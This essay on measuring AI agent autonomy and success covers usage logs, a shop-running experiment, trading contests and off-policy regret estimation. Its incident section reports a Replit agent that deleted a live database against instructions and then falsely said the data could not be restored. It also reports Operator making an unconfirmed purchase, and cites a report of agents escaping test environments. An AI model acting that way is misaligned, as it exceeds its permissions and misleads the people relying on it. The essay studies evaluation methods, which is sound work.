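Usage logs cover far more people than any trial. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company analysed sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can let the agent continue without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

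Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking every step and watch for trouble instead. This is plausible, but the same data have other possible explanations. People who reach 750 sessions didn't give up on the agent, and may have trusted it more from the beginning. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Following the same users over time on similar tasks would distinguish between these explanations.

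People interrupt the agent for several reasons, not all of them failures. In 32% of cases, they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, they had received enough help to continue by themselves. The agent also stops on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These counts don't show whether it asked at the right moments.

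The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. One turn in a thousand lasted longer than 25 minutes in autumn 2025, and longer than 45 minutes by January 2026. This increase was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, so users' habits probably contributed to it as well as the models' abilities. These durations are not comparable with METR's time horizons, which describe how long a task takes a person.

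Anthropic also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions and tended to label human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. Anthropic usually can't link the actions into whole runs or tell a test from real use. For example, it saw agents ordering cryptocurrency trades but doesn't know whether anyone executed them.

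Success is even harder to determine from logs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and uses several definitions of success. A session counts as a "verified success" if a classifier judges that the user achieved their goal and finds at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests. A looser measure includes partial success and doesn't require such evidence.

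| User's expertise in the task | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate to expert | 28–33% | 91–92% |

The choice of definition changes these rates far more than expertise does. Some of the link with expertise may also be circular, because Claude infers expertise from the same conversation. One sign it uses is whether the user corrects the agent or the agent corrects the user, so a session that goes badly could make a competent person look like a novice. Neither measure records whether anybody used the code afterwards.

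### Watching users, shops and traders

Logs contain little information about people who abandon an agent, so researchers sometimes watch people use one. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), Pradyumna Shome and colleagues asked 31 people to do typical tasks with two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents' abilities often differed from what participants had expected, and the agents didn't recognise their own limits well enough to work well with a person. Such a study can explain why people struggle, but 31 people are too few to estimate how many customers will, and nobody did the same tasks without an agent for comparison.

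An agent that runs a business has a clearer score, the money it makes or loses. In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who persuaded it to give them discounts. It also sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and the business lost money. No person ran the same shop under the same conditions, so the loss doesn't show how much worse the agent was than a human manager. The customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing the agent, which made the job harder in some ways than ordinary retail.

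The regret for one of the agent's mistakes is easy to calculate. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. Buying the drink and selling it to the customer would have earned $85. We know this only because the customer named a price, and for most of the shop's decisions nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

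Trading is an exception, because regret can be calculated from public price records. In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. Accounts this small hardly affect market prices, so the records show what almost any other position would have earned. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22%, while GPT-5 lost more than 60%, a regret of more than $6,000 against holding the cash. The comparator is as good as in a laboratory experiment, but each model traded only once, for less than three weeks, so a single lucky or unlucky bet could have decided the ranking.

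### What incidents can establish

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. A few months earlier, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler had asked Operator to find cheap eggs. The agent bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery, without asking him to confirm the purchase.

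One such case is enough to refute a claim that an agent can't do something, or that its safeguards always work. It can also show how the failure happened and suggest a test. After Lemkin's report, for instance, a tester could build a project with a live database, forbid changes, and check whether the agent leaves the database intact.

The number of incidents doesn't show how often they occur unless we also know how many runs could have produced one. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments. If 80 incidents came from 10,000 runs, the rate is 0.8%, but if they came from 10 million, it is 0.0008%. The count also depends on which incidents people notice and report. A journalist who loses $31 writes about it, but most customers don't, and a company may never notice that an agent did the wrong thing.

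About 8,000 actions in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible. That figure could serve as the denominator of an error rate, but nobody counted how many of those actions were mistakes. Dividing publicly reported incidents by a figure like this would be meaningless, since the incidents and the actions come from different products and users.

A company that checks every purchase an agent makes can put an upper limit on the rate of unauthorised purchases, even if it finds none. If an agent makes $n$ independent purchases and all of them are authorised, the rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After 500 authorised purchases, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

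### Estimating regret from a deployment log

A deployment log doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Off-policy estimation can sometimes address this by using the log of one policy to estimate how another would have performed, provided that the first policy sometimes took the actions the second would take.

Suppose an agent handles complaints about damaged goods and offers each customer either a refund or a replacement. It offers patient customers a refund 20% of the time and hurried customers a refund 80% of the time. The log of 200 complaints looks like this:

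| Customer | Offer | Times offered | Complaints resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Refund | 20 | 19 |
| Patient | Replacement | 80 | 72 |
| Hurried | Refund | 80 | 48 |
| Hurried | Replacement | 20 | 10 |

Refunds resolved a larger share of complaints than replacements did, both among patient customers and among the rest. Replacements still did better overall, resolving 82 of 100 complaints against 67 for refunds, because the agent offered them mainly to patient customers, who are easier to satisfy.

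The correction, as in Hartline and colleagues' audit of pricing algorithms, gives more weight to actions that the agent rarely took. If $\mu(a_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability with which the agent chose action $a_i$ for customer $x_i$, and $\pi(a_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability under the comparator, the comparator's estimated average reward is

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

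If the comparator always offers a refund, each complaint resolved by a refund counts 1/0.2 = 5 times if the customer was patient and 1/0.8 = 1.25 times if the customer was hurried. The estimated total is 19 × 5 + 48 × 1.25 = 155 resolved complaints. The estimate for a comparator that always offers a replacement is 72 × 1.25 + 10 × 5 = 140. The agent resolved 149, so its estimated regret is 6 against always refunding and −9 against always replacing.

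The estimate of 6 has a standard error of about 5, so even this tidy log isn't enough to determine whether the agent should have refunded everybody. The estimate also depends on knowing the agent's probabilities and everything that influenced its choice. If the agent could tell from a customer's tone who would accept a replacement, and the log didn't record the tone, the weights would be wrong.

Estimating how a comparator would have performed from an agent's records is usually harder when the agent is a language model. Developers can rarely say how likely the agent was to take a given action, because many different texts can express the same one. Long runs add to the difficulty because the weights for successive steps multiply. If the agent has a 50% chance of matching the comparator at each of 20 steps, only about one run in a million will match it throughout, and that run will carry a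 weight of about a million.

A company can avoid most of these problems by randomising one decision and recording the probability of each option. Arena does this when it assigns each session to a random model. The comparator is then "always use model A", and because each session continues to its end, the result includes how the user reacted along the way. A shop could do the same with the choice between a refund and a replacement. But some customers will get the worse option, so the method suits decisions where either choice is acceptable, not destructive actions such as deleting a live database.
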